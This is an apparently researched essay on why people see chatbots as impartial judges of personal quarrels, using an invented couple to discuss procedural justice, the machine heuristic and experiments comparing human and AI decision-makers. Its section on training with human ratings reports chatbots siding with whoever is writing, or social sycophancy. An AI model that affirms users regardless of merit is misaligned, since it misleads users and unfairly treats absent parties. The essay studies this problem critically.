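# The perceived impartiality of machines and AI as an arbiter of personal disputes

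## What impartiality requires of someone who judges a dispute

To judge a dispute impartially is to give no party weight because of who they are or because they are the one asking. People have long expected this of courts and umpires and, less formally, of the relative who settles a family argument. Many people now also take their private quarrels to chatbots, which are conversational programs such as ChatGPT. Chatbots run on large language models, systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Part of their appeal is the belief that a machine takes no sides, which psychologists trace to a mental shortcut called the machine heuristic. This belief is about perceived objectivity, or how neutral people think a source is, and a source can seem neutral without being impartial. Before chatbots existed, philosophers and psychologists had already worked out much of what fair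 judging requires.

### One quarrel and three roles

In an invented case, Ines and Tom have lived together for four years. Ines discovers that Tom messaged his former girlfriend and then deleted the message. They argue, and that evening Ines describes the dispute to a chatbot and asks whether she is wrong to be angry.

An arbiter would tell Ines either that Tom was wrong to hide the message or that she was wrong to treat it as a betrayal. A mediator would help the two of them agree, perhaps on what each will tell the other about old partners, without ruling on who was wrong. An adviser would work for Ines alone and help her decide what to do next.

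The roles also differ in how much control they leave the parties. *What Is Procedural Justice?* (Tyler, 1988) uses a distinction by the psychologists John Thibaut and Laurens Walker between process control, the opportunity to present evidence, and decision control, the say over the outcome. Both parties present their evidence to an arbiter but give up the decision. They keep both kinds of control with a mediator. Ines keeps the decision when she consults an adviser, and she also has all the process control because Tom is not there.

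The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002, revised 2026) notes that common-sense morality requires impartiality mostly of people in particular positions, such as judges and umpires, and counts loyalty to friends and family as a virtue. A friend who takes Ines's side does nothing wrong, as long as both of them know that this is support and not a ruling. Ines, however, has asked the chatbot for a verdict in a situation that allows only advice. If she then shows Tom the answer as a neutral finding, she is treating the chatbot as an arbiter after it acted as her adviser.

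### Favouring nobody is not enough

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition of impartiality. On this definition, a person is impartial toward a group in a given respect if, when acting in that respect, they are not influenced by which members gain or lose. Calling someone impartial therefore requires naming both the group and the respect. In the quarrel, the group is Ines and Tom, and the respect is how blame is assigned. A chatbot could be impartial between men and women, and between one user and the next, but still favor whoever is typing.

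The definition also covers only what must not influence a decision, so an impartial decision can still be a bad one. In the encyclopedia's example, a parent has promised an heirloom to one of two sons but tosses a coin to decide who gets it. The toss favours neither son, but it ignores the promise. A coin toss would be an equally impartial and equally poor way to settle the quarrel between Ines and Tom.

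### Leventhal's rules of fair procedure

Researchers who study procedural justice, the fairness of how someone reaches a decision rather than of its outcome, have examined what else a fair judge needs. In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules, which Tyler sets out. Each applies differently when the judge is a chatbot that has only Ines's account.

*Consistency* means treating people alike, and doing so over time. The chatbot is consistent if it would judge a message hidden by Ines the same way it judges the one Tom hid. *Bias suppression* means keeping favouritism out of the procedure. The obvious danger here is that the chatbot will favour Ines because she is the user, more than that it will be prejudiced against Tom. *Accuracy* means that the procedure produces good decisions. Even if Ines is honest, she may leave out that Tom was sending his condolences to the former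 girlfriend, whose father had just died, because she does not know it.

*Correctability* means that there is a way to correct a wrong decision. Ines can add details and ask again, but Tom cannot appeal a verdict he has never seen. A user who dislikes an answer can also keep rewording the question until they get one they prefer. *Representation* means that the people affected by a decision take part in making it, and Tom takes no part. *Ethicality* means that the process meets general standards of fairness and morality, which Tyler measured as politeness and concern for people's rights. The chatbot may be polite to Ines, but she is sharing Tom's private correspondence with it without asking him.

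A more capable model might do better on consistency and bias suppression, but it could not provide representation. Without representation, accuracy and correctability also suffer.

People weigh some features of a procedure more than others when they judge whether they were treated fairly. Tyler interviewed 652 Chicago residents by telephone in 1984 about recent dealings with the police or the courts, and estimated how much each feature contributed to their sense that the procedure was fair. Overall, how hard the officials seemed to try to be fair carried the most weight (0.30 on a standardised scale), followed by honesty (0.23) and ethicality (0.21). Representation and the quality of the decision came next at 0.17 each, although representation mattered most in disputes. Direct ratings of bias counted for only 0.07, and consistency had no significant weight of its own.

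Tyler suggests that consistency mattered little because people who have had a single encounter lack the information to compare it with others. Instead, they infer motives from what they can observe. Ines is in much the same position because she sees the answer she got but not the one Tom would have got. The study is correlational and concerns human officials, so it helps explain how people reason about fairness but doesn't directly measure how they judge chatbots.

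### Qualities that pass for impartiality

A judge can be consistent without being impartial. One who always sides with whoever speaks first follows a consistent rule but is partial in every case. Consistency is easy to confuse with impartiality, which is most commonly characterised as treating "like cases alike", according to the Encyclopedia.com article *Impartiality*. Getting the same answer twice from a chatbot is also weak evidence of impartiality because its verdict may change when the same conflict is told differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave 2,939 everyday dilemmas to four models released in 2024 and 2025. Two of them, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hardly ever varied when they judged the same text repeatedly. But across all four models, 24.3% of verdicts changed when the researchers retold the conflict in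 a different narrative voice, compared with 7.5% after trivial edits.

People may also take a lack of emotion for fairness, but philosophers disagree about whether a fair judge should be unemotional. In 1952 Roderick Firth described an "ideal observer" whose judgements would define what is right. This observer knows all the relevant non-moral facts, has no particular interests and feels no emotion. A chatbot may look like that observer, but it lacks the facts, and critics doubt that its lack of emotion would help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Iris Marion Young's objection that nobody can reason about a moral question from no standpoint at all, or without caring how it comes out. To judge how badly Tom's secrecy hurt Ines, a judge has to understand what she was hurt about. Amartya Sen's alternative seems better suited to a quarrel. He argues that impartiality comes from considering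 many viewpoints, which in this case would mean listening to Tom.

*How do We Know When We are Treated Fairly?* (2015), a review of research on justice rules, classifies politeness and respect as interpersonal justice, separate from procedural rules such as voice and consistent treatment. People tend to associate the two. Among Tyler's respondents, the politeness of officials correlated at 0.47 with how hard the officials seemed to try to be fair. But a reply can express equal sympathy for both partners and still put all the blame on Tom. An even split of the blame is not necessarily impartial either, since it would favour Tom if he had been lying for a year.

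### The missing party

A judge who favors neither party can still go wrong after hearing only one side. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested how well people allow for the missing side. They gave students summaries of six legal cases and asked them to guess how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides' arguments, had voted for the plaintiff. Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments guessed 12.3 on average, those who read only the defendant's guessed 9.5, and those who read both guessed 11.3.

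Students who read only one side's arguments leaned toward that side, although the set-up should have made it easy to correct for the missing one. They had no stake in the cases, the instructions told them repeatedly that they were seeing one side, and the arguments added no facts to a background summary that everyone received. They were also more confident than fully informed readers, giving narrower ranges around their guesses, but their guesses were at best equally accurate. When actors delivered longer arguments on video, the gap widened to 12.6 against 7.7. It was largest in cases where both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, which is probably true of many quarrels that people take to an outsider.

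Brenner and colleagues asked some students, before they guessed, whether they expected the unseen side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. This simple step cut the average gap between plaintiff-only and defendant-only readers from 7.1 votes to 2.7. Asking a chatbot to consider what Tom would say may help in a similar way, but it can only correct neglect of his side. The students already had all the facts of the case, whereas a chatbot that hasn't been told about the funeral can't learn of it by imagining Tom's reply. This limit applies even if language models are less biased than the students were.

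### How training on human ratings can reward agreement

Chatbots may also be partial, and one likely cause is the way developers train them. A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. Developers then have people compare pairs of answers to the same message and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which scores any answer by what the raters tended to prefer. Finally, they adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, while keeping it fairly close to its earlier behaviour. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

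Training can make a model flatter people even if nobody involved wants it to, as long as raters slightly prefer answers that take the writer's side, other things being equal. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this effect. In an idealised version of the training, each answer's probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training pressure. To take invented numbers, suppose that a model backs Ines half the time before training, that answers backing her score 0.5 higher than answers challenging her, and that β is 2. Training then raises the odds of backing her from 1:1 to about 2.7:1, which is a probability of about 73%. If the challenging answers had scored higher, the same training would have made the model more willing to challenge her.

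Whether reward models score agreement above correction is therefore an empirical question. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which the user leaned toward a wrong answer, and used public reward models to score replies that agreed with the user and replies that corrected the error. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, so correction scored higher on most of them. In their analysis, the bias attaches to the writer's stance rather than to one side of an issue, so in a quarrel the same reward model can give higher scores to replies that side with Ines when she writes and with Tom when he writes.

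Raters' own preference for agreeable answers looks modest overall. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, examined three large collections of human ratings. The share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common result, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. This weakens the simple explanation that raters just like flattery.

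The figures are less reassuring for the kind of question Ines asked. When a user made an unfounded moral or interpersonal claim, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public vote on competing answers. It was 3.4 points in a collection Anthropic gathered from paid crowdworkers, and slightly negative in one from annotators in five countries. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own messages. The Chatbot Arena result is consistent with this, but the collections differ in many other ways.

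Developers also use language models as raters, with written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that criteria for a value such as "social harmony" could reward a model for not correcting a user who was wrong. Training a small model on criteria that emphasised such values produced unwarranted agreement in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for criteria that favoured the opposite. Placing a short profile of the user before the question had a larger effect, adding about 7 points on average across 14 models. When a model excessively affirms the user's actions, viewpoint or self-image, researchers call this social sycophancy.

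### The AITA forum as a yardstick

To find out whether a chatbot favors one side, researchers need something to compare its verdicts with. Many use r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), a Reddit forum that began in 2013 and had 24.5 million members in August 2026. A user describes a conflict from their own life and asks whether they were at fault. Readers reply with a label and their reasons, and vote on one another's replies. The label in the top-voted reply becomes the forum's verdict.

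| Label | Stands for | Meaning if Ines were the poster |
|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the asshole | Ines is at fault |
| NTA | Not the asshole | Tom is at fault |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Both are at fault |
| NAH | No assholes here | Neither is at fault |
| INFO | More information needed | Readers cannot judge yet |

The forum has thousands of real conflicts, each judged by strangers who have little reason to please the poster. If a model keeps clearing posters whom the crowd blamed after reading the same text, that suggests the model is lenient toward the narrator. It doesn't prove the model wrong, because the votes reflect what one self-selected, English-speaking community thinks. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that moral judgements of this kind have no defined correct answer to score a model against.

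The crowd has also heard only one side. A model that matched the forum on every post would reproduce people's reactions to the poster's account, which is different from judging fairly between the poster and the person they complain about. Readers can answer INFO and ask questions, and a chatbot in ordinary use can question Ines, but it will still hear only from her.

The boundaries between the five categories are unclear. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people sort 100 free-form chatbot answers into these categories, the two agreed on 66%. They agreed on 89% when the only question was whether the answer blamed the narrator, so comparisons on that question are more dependable.

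## Why people expect machines to be impartial

Ines has probably never seen a chatbot's verdicts compared with those of a Reddit crowd, so if she expects it to be neutral about Tom, she must be relying on something other than its record. Researchers most often explain this expectation with the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut of assuming that a source has machine-like traits, such as accuracy and fairness, because it is a machine. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies the psychology of media at Penn State, introduced the idea in 2008 to explain how people judge what they read on a screen. Researchers have tested it mainly on news, fact-checks and online services, so applying it to personal disputes requires some inference.

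### From a label to a verdict

People online meet more information than they can check, and they often can't tell who produced it. Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, argues that they therefore judge it partly by features of the technology. A cue on the screen, such as a label or a robotic name, shows that the source is a machine and activates the person's existing belief, roughly that machines are objective and have no ideology. That belief then affects how the person judges whatever the source produces. In Ines's case, the cue is the name at the top of the chat window, the belief is that computers don't take sides, and the judgement is that the chatbot's opinion of Tom is neutral.

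The shortcut operates only under three conditions, which Sundar takes from earlier research on persuasion: the person has to notice the cue, the belief has to come to mind easily, and it has to be relevant to the question. Ines, for example, would need to believe that computers are fair, not just that they are good at arithmetic. People usually apply the shortcut automatically and can seldom explain why a message struck them as credible. But they can also apply it on purpose, as Ines would if she chose the chatbot over her sister because her sister has never liked Tom.

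Sundar later proposed the machine heuristic as the probable explanation for a result from an experiment he published with Clifford Nass in 2001. Participants rated identical online news stories, which the researchers attributed to news editors, other users, the participants' own selection or the computer. Participants rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer had chosen them than when they thought editors had. However, Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, points out that the computer had no similar advantage over the editors in credibility, liking or representativeness. Overall, participants favoured the stories attributed to other users.

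### The airline-booking experiment

A better test measures the belief separately and checks whether it changes how people respond to the label. Sundar and Kim did this in *Machine Heuristic* (2019) with 160 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant used a chat agent, either human or machine, to find and buy a plane ticket. After giving the flight details, the agent asked for a credit card number, and participants reported whether they intended to provide it. Their responses to five statements about interacting with machines measured how strongly they believed machines are secure and trustworthy.

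Participants were more willing to give the number to the machine, but this difference depended on the belief. People who held it strongly were more willing than others to disclose to a machine, but no more willing to disclose to a human. Sundar says in Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* that the kind of agent made no difference to people who did not hold the belief.

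The theory predicts this pattern, because a label can activate only a belief that someone already holds. The pattern also counts against the simpler explanation that believers are just trusting people, since they would then have trusted the human agent more as well. But the study was small and measured intentions. The belief was also about security, so the result better explains why Ines might tell a chatbot about Tom's deleted message than why she would accept its verdict.

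### Fair and rigid at once

Researchers had no standard way to measure the belief until Yang and Sundar (2024) developed a questionnaire for it in an article also titled *Machine heuristic*. They drew possible items from their own definition of the concept and from an open-ended survey of 270 people. They then gave these items to 448 people and used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to rise and fall together. A third survey of 411 people confirmed the structure. The resulting scale uses seven items to measure how strongly a person holds the belief. Yang and Sundar also identified six groups of words that people use to describe machines, which they treat as the components of the belief: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

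In a judge of personal disputes, "fair" and "rigid" could describe the same quality. A rigid judge can't be charmed or worn down. If Tom is more persuasive than Ines and usually wins their arguments, she may want a judge that applies the same standard to both of them however well he talks. But this rigidity would be a fault if the standard were "deleting a message is deceitful" and Tom had deleted one to keep someone else's bereavement private. Fairness in a quarrel often depends on recognizing when a rule doesn't fit, which a rigid judge can't do.

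Language models are also less rigid than this description implies. The models Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested often changed their verdicts when the narrative voice changed. People who turn to a chatbot because they think it can't be swayed are expecting it to behave like older machines.

### Rules without a will

Sociologists and historians call the ideal behind this expectation *mechanical objectivity*, which means producing a result by applying standard rules, with no room for anyone's wishes or discretion. *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* (2025) traces the idea through several fields. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison found it in scientists' use of photography, and others have found it in accounting. The sociologist Max Weber thought that modern bureaucracies owe their legitimacy to a similar principle, that officials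 should apply the rules without regard to who is involved.

Machines seem to suit this ideal because, on this view, they have no will or dislikes to restrain. A human judge who dislikes one party has to try to keep that dislike out of the verdict, and nobody can be sure that the effort worked. Mechanical objectivity and the machine heuristic are compatible explanations. Mechanical objectivity is a cultural ideal that may supply the belief that machines are impartial, and the machine heuristic describes how an individual comes to use that belief.

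Like consistency, following rules does not guarantee freedom from bias. *Heartless Rulez!* gives the example of a program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, which may follow its rules perfectly and still discriminate against people of colour or predict badly. A domestic rule can also affect one partner more than the other. "Contact with a former partner is a breach of trust" applies to both Ines and Tom, but it will count against Tom far more often if he is still friends with his former girlfriend and Ines is not in touch with any former partner.

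### No motives, and no people

People may also trust machines because machines have no motives of their own. Penn State's account of the airline-booking study suggests that people believe machines don't gossip or try to use their information unlawfully. Ines could reason similarly about a quarrel. Her sister may enjoy hearing the worst about Tom, and their mutual friends may want to keep the peace, but a chatbot isn't part of the family and has no friendship to protect.

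She would be right about that much, but Sundar warns that the people who build and run a machine can have motives even if the machine has none. Training on human ratings can also make a chatbot favor its user without anyone intending it.

The idea that machines have no will may also affect how people react when a decision goes badly. *How do people react to AI failure?* (Jones-Jang and Park, 2023) reports experiments that described outcomes such as a fatal operation and a lost lawsuit. Participants thought that an AI had less control over the result than a human expert, and this made them more lenient about its fairness. However, their reactions to inconsistent performance made them harsher on the AI. People who expect a machine to be perfectly consistent may therefore turn against it sharply when it isn't. This is one way people develop algorithm aversion, a preference for a human over an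 algorithm even when the algorithm does as well or better.

People may also see machines as impartial mainly because they see other people as biased. Molina and Sundar (2024), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, studied reactions to automated content moderation, the removal of harmful posts from online platforms. People who distrusted other humans tended to be more positive toward machines. Fear of AI, political ideology and "power usage" (how expertly someone uses technology) also helped predict people's opinions of the machine. Araujo, Brosius and colleagues (2023), in *Humans vs. AI*, add privacy concerns and enjoyment of effortful thinking to the traits that matter when people evaluate AI and humans in such roles.

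A study described in PsyPost's *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints* suggests something similar. The chatbot presented several perspectives on each topic, and people with strong conspiracy beliefs liked it even more than other participants did. The researchers suspect, but did not establish, that these people feel mainstream media is biased against them, so a chatbot that treated their views equally seemed fair. If they are right, someone who thinks all their relatives take the other side in a family dispute may also find a chatbot neutral simply because it takes their version seriously.

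### The negative machine heuristic

The same label can also bring a negative belief to mind. Molina and Sundar distinguish the *positive machine heuristic*, that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, from the *negative machine heuristic*, that they can't make nuanced, subjective judgements. *Heartless Rulez!* connects the negative view with an ideal of empathic understanding, the capacity to share what another person feels and wants. It gives the example of a driver who gets a parking ticket for being three minutes late after helping a friend find her keys. Most people would think the ticket unfair even though it follows the rule.

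Quarrels between partners are full of such circumstances. People might happily let a machine settle a question of fact, such as whether Tom deleted a message. The negative heuristic would make them wary of its answer on whether the deletion was cowardly, tactful or cruel, which depends on the history of the relationship and on what each partner understood at the time.

Both beliefs can affect trust in the same study. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, showed 291 American adults posts that either an AI or human fact-checkers had flagged as false. Some posts came with contrary evidence, others with a note about suspicious wording, and the rest with no explanation. Trust depended on how strongly the interface triggered each belief. The interface was more likely to trigger the negative belief when the system claimed to have weighed evidence than when it had only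 spotted suspicious wording. People trusted the AI and the human fact-checkers about equally. In Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, Liao says the two beliefs offset each other.

Judging a quarrel is more like weighing evidence than spotting odd phrases, so the negative belief should be strong there. People can hold that belief and still expect a machine to be neutral, because a source can seem unbiased without seeming trustworthy. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, an experiment on political news, people trusted human journalists more than AI journalists and had more positive attitudes toward them, but thought the AI journalists were less biased. Ines could likewise believe that a chatbot isn't biased against Tom but doubt that it understands him.

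### Does the label activate the belief?

Waddell argues that most studies don't measure the machine heuristic. Researchers find that people rate a machine differently from a human and assume the heuristic is the cause. To measure it directly, he gave 820 Americans a news article about the weather or the stock market, with the byline "Blake Campbell, reporter" or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter". Some versions added a contested claim, for instance that high temperatures were evidence of climate change. Participants then rated two statements on a seven-point scale: that a story written by an algorithm must be objective, and that it must be free of bias.

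Average agreement was 2.89, well below the midpoint of 4, and the algorithm's byline did not significantly raise it. Readers did not see the algorithm's articles as significantly less biased than Campbell's, even when the topic was divisive. Overlooking the byline does not fully explain these results. No more than 53% of readers could correctly say who had written the article unless they saw a notice before it. About 98% of those who saw the notice could, and they found the human's article more credible.

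These results don't fit well with the idea that people automatically assume a machine is neutral. The wording of the statements may explain some of the disagreement, since someone can think algorithms are usually less biased than reporters without believing they *must* be free of bias. Waddell also notes that agreeing with a rule isn't the same as using it. But an algorithm's byline didn't make the articles seem less biased, as it should have if readers were using the shortcut.

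*Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026) reported a similar result from a study of 233 people, who saw a short tweet, accurate or inaccurate, from the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who endorsed the machine heuristic more strongly rated the source as more objective, more credible and less biased. Whether the profile was human or AI made no significant difference in the sample as a whole. It made a difference only among strong believers in the heuristic, but the researchers ran that analysis after seeing the main results, so the finding is tentative and needs follow-up. Jung and colleagues use the term "evanishing effect" to describe how people recognise the label but it no longer consistently changes their evaluations.

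Other evidence is also mixed. In Ptaszek and Metzger's experiment (*Equally Credible?*, 2026), participants found material labelled as AI-written or human-written mostly equally credible, although they slightly preferred social media posts by humans. *Are you aware of what you are watching?* (2022) reports that people with high trust in machines had a negative attitude toward recommendations, the opposite of what the positive heuristic would suggest.

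### Explanation or new name?

Saying that Ines thinks the chatbot is neutral "because of the machine heuristic" may mean only that she thinks machines are neutral. The theory explains more than that if people hold the belief before they meet the source, the label brings it to mind, and it then changes their judgement of machines more than of humans. The airline-booking experiment fits this account well. Waddell's results count against the claim that the label brings the belief to mind. Jung and colleagues' results raise a different doubt. Belief in the heuristic went with higher ratings across a sample that included people judging a human, so the questions may have partly measured a general readiness to think well of sources.

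The negative heuristic makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute. If people rate a machine above a human, the positive belief was stronger; if they rate it lower, the negative belief was stronger; if there is no difference, the two cancelled out. This reasoning is persuasive only when researchers measure both beliefs, as Liao and colleagues did, and when they can predict which one a given task will bring to mind.

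The machine heuristic also conflicts with an older theory, known as "computers are social actors", that people unthinkingly treat computers as they treat other people. Eun-Ju Lee, a communication researcher at Seoul National University, explains the problem in an interview, *Minding the source* (Lee and Lin, 2025). Mental shortcuts have most influence when people aren't thinking hard, so the heuristic should make people distinguish most sharply between machines and humans when they are paying least attention. But according to the older theory, that is exactly when people treat the two alike. Lee proposes that the heuristic affects people only when they become conscious of the source, which happens when something contradicts their expectations.

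Lee says the proposal still needs testing. If it is right, Ines might chat with the program much as she would with a friend and think of it as a machine only when a reply surprises her. The belief in its neutrality might then matter most when a reply contradicts her, or when she shows the answer to Tom and he asks why he should care.

On present evidence, the machine heuristic describes how people differ better than it explains how a label affects everyone. Some people do believe that machines are objective, and this belief correlates with how objective they find a source. Few of the experiments show that the word "AI" alone makes a source seem impartial.

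### From calculators to conversation

The belief that machines are impartial formed around machines that were very unlike chatbots. A calculator gives everyone the same answer, which anyone can check, and it has no information about which answer the user wants. Jones-Jang and Park note that people commonly start out believing that AI is preprogrammed, objective and consistent, and that they often get their first impressions from the media because they have little direct experience of it.

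A chatbot, by contrast, receives the user's wording and evident hopes as part of its input, and its training may have taught it to respond to both. Ines can't see this in a single reply, and people may overlook problems with training even when they can see the data. In a study led by Sundar and reported in *PSU Study: People Trust AI More Than They Should*, participants saw the training data for a system that recognises emotions. All the happy faces were white and all the unhappy ones were Black, but most participants didn't notice the bias. They may have trusted the system too much or not known how training examples shape what it learns.

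Sundar predicted in 2008 that a human-like interface would weaken the machine heuristic and strengthen a competing one, *social presence*, the sense of dealing with a social being. By that reasoning, a chatbot that converses warmly and fluently should seem less neutral than a plain one. He also thought social presence might make emotional content more credible, and cited Ramona, an early online chatbot that was very successful at getting strangers to trust and confide in it.

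The two impressions may also combine. Ines might confide in the chatbot because it sounds sympathetic, then believe its verdict because she knows it is a computer. That would be risky, since a person who mistakes a sympathetic answer for a neutral one has little reason to discount it.

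## Experiments comparing human and machine decision-makers

Researchers can also study what people expect of machines by describing a decision and changing only who made it. Some participants read that a manager or a judge decided, and others read that an AI did. Researchers assign the versions at random, so a reliable difference between the groups comes from the description of the decision-maker. Most of these experiments use vignettes, short invented situations that participants either imagine themselves in or judge from outside. Depending on the experiment, participants rate how impartial the decision-maker is, rate how fair the decision was, or say whom they would rather have decide, and people who think the machine is more impartial often still prefer the human.

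### Impartial, but not the first choice

In 2022, researchers in Ireland, Canada and New Zealand published three experiments on the gap between seeing AI as impartial and wanting it to decide. In the first, 119 people imagined applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced HR manager would decide by personal judgement and one where an AI program would decide using large amounts of data. Participants rated which was more impartial on a slider from -10 (the human) to +10 (the AI). The average was 4.18, clearly towards the AI, but 76.7% wanted the manager to decide about them.

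Of the minority who chose the AI, 93% did so because they thought it was less biased. People who chose the manager often did so because they thought a person could be swayed. One wrote, "The machine doesn't take into account my charm." On average, participants also thought they had a better chance of getting the job with the manager.

The second experiment made the human's bias explicit. In it, 369 people chose between a biased human and a program that considered only merit, in decisions about getting a job, keeping one, entering a university and obtaining a loan. The share who chose the human was 63% when the bias favoured them, 19% when it worked against them, and 37% when they knew the human was biased but not in which direction.

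Most participants were therefore willing to give up impartiality when they expected to gain from doing so. But self-interest doesn't explain why almost a fifth preferred a human with a known prejudice against them to a program that would judge them on merit. They may have disliked the idea of a machine deciding, or not believed that the program was as impartial as described.

In the third experiment, 318 people imagined being a retail manager who was applying for a new post and could choose their interviewer. Of those who imagined that their profession respected them, 19.3% chose an AI over a human, compared with 41.4% of those who imagined that it looked down on them. Expecting prejudice made people more than twice as likely to choose the AI, though most still chose the human.

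Drawing attention to human bias thus makes AI look better, and the effect seems strongest when the bias is certain and the machine's neutrality is guaranteed. However, all three experiments used hypothetical decisions, and people might choose differently if a real job were at stake.

### A judge one can sway

The applicant who relied on charm wanted a judge who could be swayed, which is slightly different from wanting favouritism. A biased judge helps the favoured person whatever that person does, while a judge who can be swayed gives everyone a chance to argue, explain or plead. People who expect to benefit may prefer either to a strictly impartial judge. The experiments tested favouritism directly, but the idea that people also value a judge they can sway is inferred from participants' comments and their belief that the manager improved their chances.

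This wish can be honest. A job applicant may want to explain an employment gap that would look bad in the data, and under Leventhal's representation rule a fair procedure should let them. People who choose a human could want to be heard or to be favoured, and these experiments can't distinguish between the two motives.

People's reactions to punishment suggest that they also value a human's ability to show mercy. In one game, players contributed to a common fund and could be fined for contributing too little. Rule-breakers preferred to have an algorithm set the penalty when their violation was large and they didn't know how severe the penalty would be. Players generally thought human and algorithmic penalties were equally fair, but they thought a human was fairer when the human chose a lighter penalty.

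In a personal quarrel, the person who might arbitrate instead of a machine is rarely a stranger. If Ines and Tom were choosing between a chatbot and Ines's sister, who has never liked Tom, the hiring experiments suggest that Ines would prefer her sister and Tom would prefer the chatbot. If the choice were between a chatbot and Tom's brother, their preferences might reverse. Someone who suggests asking an AI may therefore do so because they expect to do badly with the humans available, rather than because they trust machines.

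Ines can also talk to a chatbot, which she couldn't do with the hiring program. She can explain, object and appeal for sympathy, as she could with a person. A chatbot may therefore attract people who hope to influence its decision, as well as those who want a judge that nobody can influence.

### Losing to a machine

In *For Me or Against Me?*, Choi and Chao (2024) ran six experiments with 2,794 participants to test how people's view of AI decision-makers depends on whether a decision went their way. They theorized that people who win have little reason to examine who decided, while people who lose look for signs of bias and find fewer in a machine.

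Three of the experiments involved disputes between colleagues. In the first, 177 students at a university in Asia imagined being an intern who disagreed with another intern about who deserved a job offer and credit for a project. Either an HR manager with ten years' experience or an AI trained on ten years of personnel data settled the dispute. Participants rated how fair, unbiased and impartial the decision-maker was, and the researchers averaged the three ratings into a fairness score from 1 to 7.

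Participants who lost rated the AI 0.72 points fairer than the manager. Among those who won, there was no significant difference. Losing lowered the manager's fairness rating by 1.84 points and the AI's by 0.89.

The second experiment repeated the test with 421 American adults, most of them employed, using a dispute over a bonus. Losers rated the AI 0.53 points fairer than the manager, while winners' ratings of the two again did not differ significantly. When participants lost, the fairness rating fell by 2.35 points for the manager and 1.51 for the AI. In both experiments, the outcome affected perceived fairness more than the judge's identity did.

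Choi and Chao next studied blame instead of disputes. Participants imagined that they had caused a car accident by speeding on the way to cover a colleague's shift. The company either let them off, suspended them for three months or dismissed them. In an American sample of 248 and an international one of 638, the AI's advantage appeared only when they were dismissed. Participants who thought the decision-maker fairer were more willing to accept the decision and stay committed to the company.

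These effects on acceptance are indirect. The statistical model estimates them through perceived fairness, and they do not by themselves establish that people accepted the AI's decisions more often overall. In an article for managers, Chao and Choi put the point more strongly, warning that when an AI makes a bad decision, "the primary risk is not rebellion, but resignation". The concern is reasonable, but the experiments measured reactions to imaginary decisions, not whether employees failed to appeal real ones.

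In an earlier conference poster, *Fairness Vs. Sociability*, Choi and Chao (2021) reported that people reacted more negatively to favourable decisions from an AI than from a human because the AI seemed less sociable. This is compatible with the later results, since people can find a decision cold without thinking it unfair.

### Why an unemotional judge seems fair

The fourth experiment used an actual task, in which 218 students clicked on dots as they appeared on a screen. Either an AI or a research assistant supposedly assessed their practice round. Every student then heard that their performance was unsatisfactory and that they had to do five more rounds. Those who thought an AI had decided this rated the decision-maker as fairer, and students who gave higher fairness ratings tended to score better in the final round.

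Choi and Chao also asked participants how objective and how unemotional the decision-maker seemed. Both perceptions helped explain the AI's higher fairness ratings, but only unemotionality significantly linked the AI to the final score through fairness. This result fits the machine heuristic but refines it, since participants who lost seem to have been reassured more by the thought that the machine had nothing against them than by the thought that machines get things right.

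Choi and Chao suggest that an unfavourable decision might seem less fair when it comes from an AI that expresses empathy, although people usually take bad news better from an empathetic human. They also doubt that being unemotional would help in mediation, where the mediator has to understand how both parties feel.

### What the reminder of AI bias changed

In the last experiment, 1,092 people from around the world imagined losing the dispute over the bonus. One group read that an HR manager had decided and another that an AI had. A third group read that an AI had decided, and also that AI learns from past human decisions and can reproduce their biases. Choi and Chao report that the AI seemed fairer than the manager to people who hadn't read about these biases, but not significantly fairer to those who had.

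The statistics are less decisive than that summary implies. Choi and Chao compared each group with the average of all three, not with the manager. On the seven-point scale, the AI scored 0.14 above this average without the reminder and 0.01 above it with the reminder, so the manager must have scored 0.15 below it. The AI therefore scored about 0.29 points higher than the manager without the reminder and 0.16 higher with it.

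The reminder, one short paragraph, seems to have cut the lead by nearly half, but the analysis doesn't test whether the remaining lead of 0.16 points differs from zero. It also doesn't directly test whether the two AI groups differ from each other. Choi and Chao offer a comparison for this purpose, but it again measures the reminded group's distance from the overall average, so it yields the same coefficient of 0.01. The results are consistent with the reminder weakening the effect, but they don't show that it removes the effect.

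### Robot judges

In 1977 the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato speculated that law might seem more impartial to ordinary people if computers took over some of judges' work. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested a related idea by asking Americans how fair they found human and AI proceedings. Their results were the opposite of Choi and Chao's.

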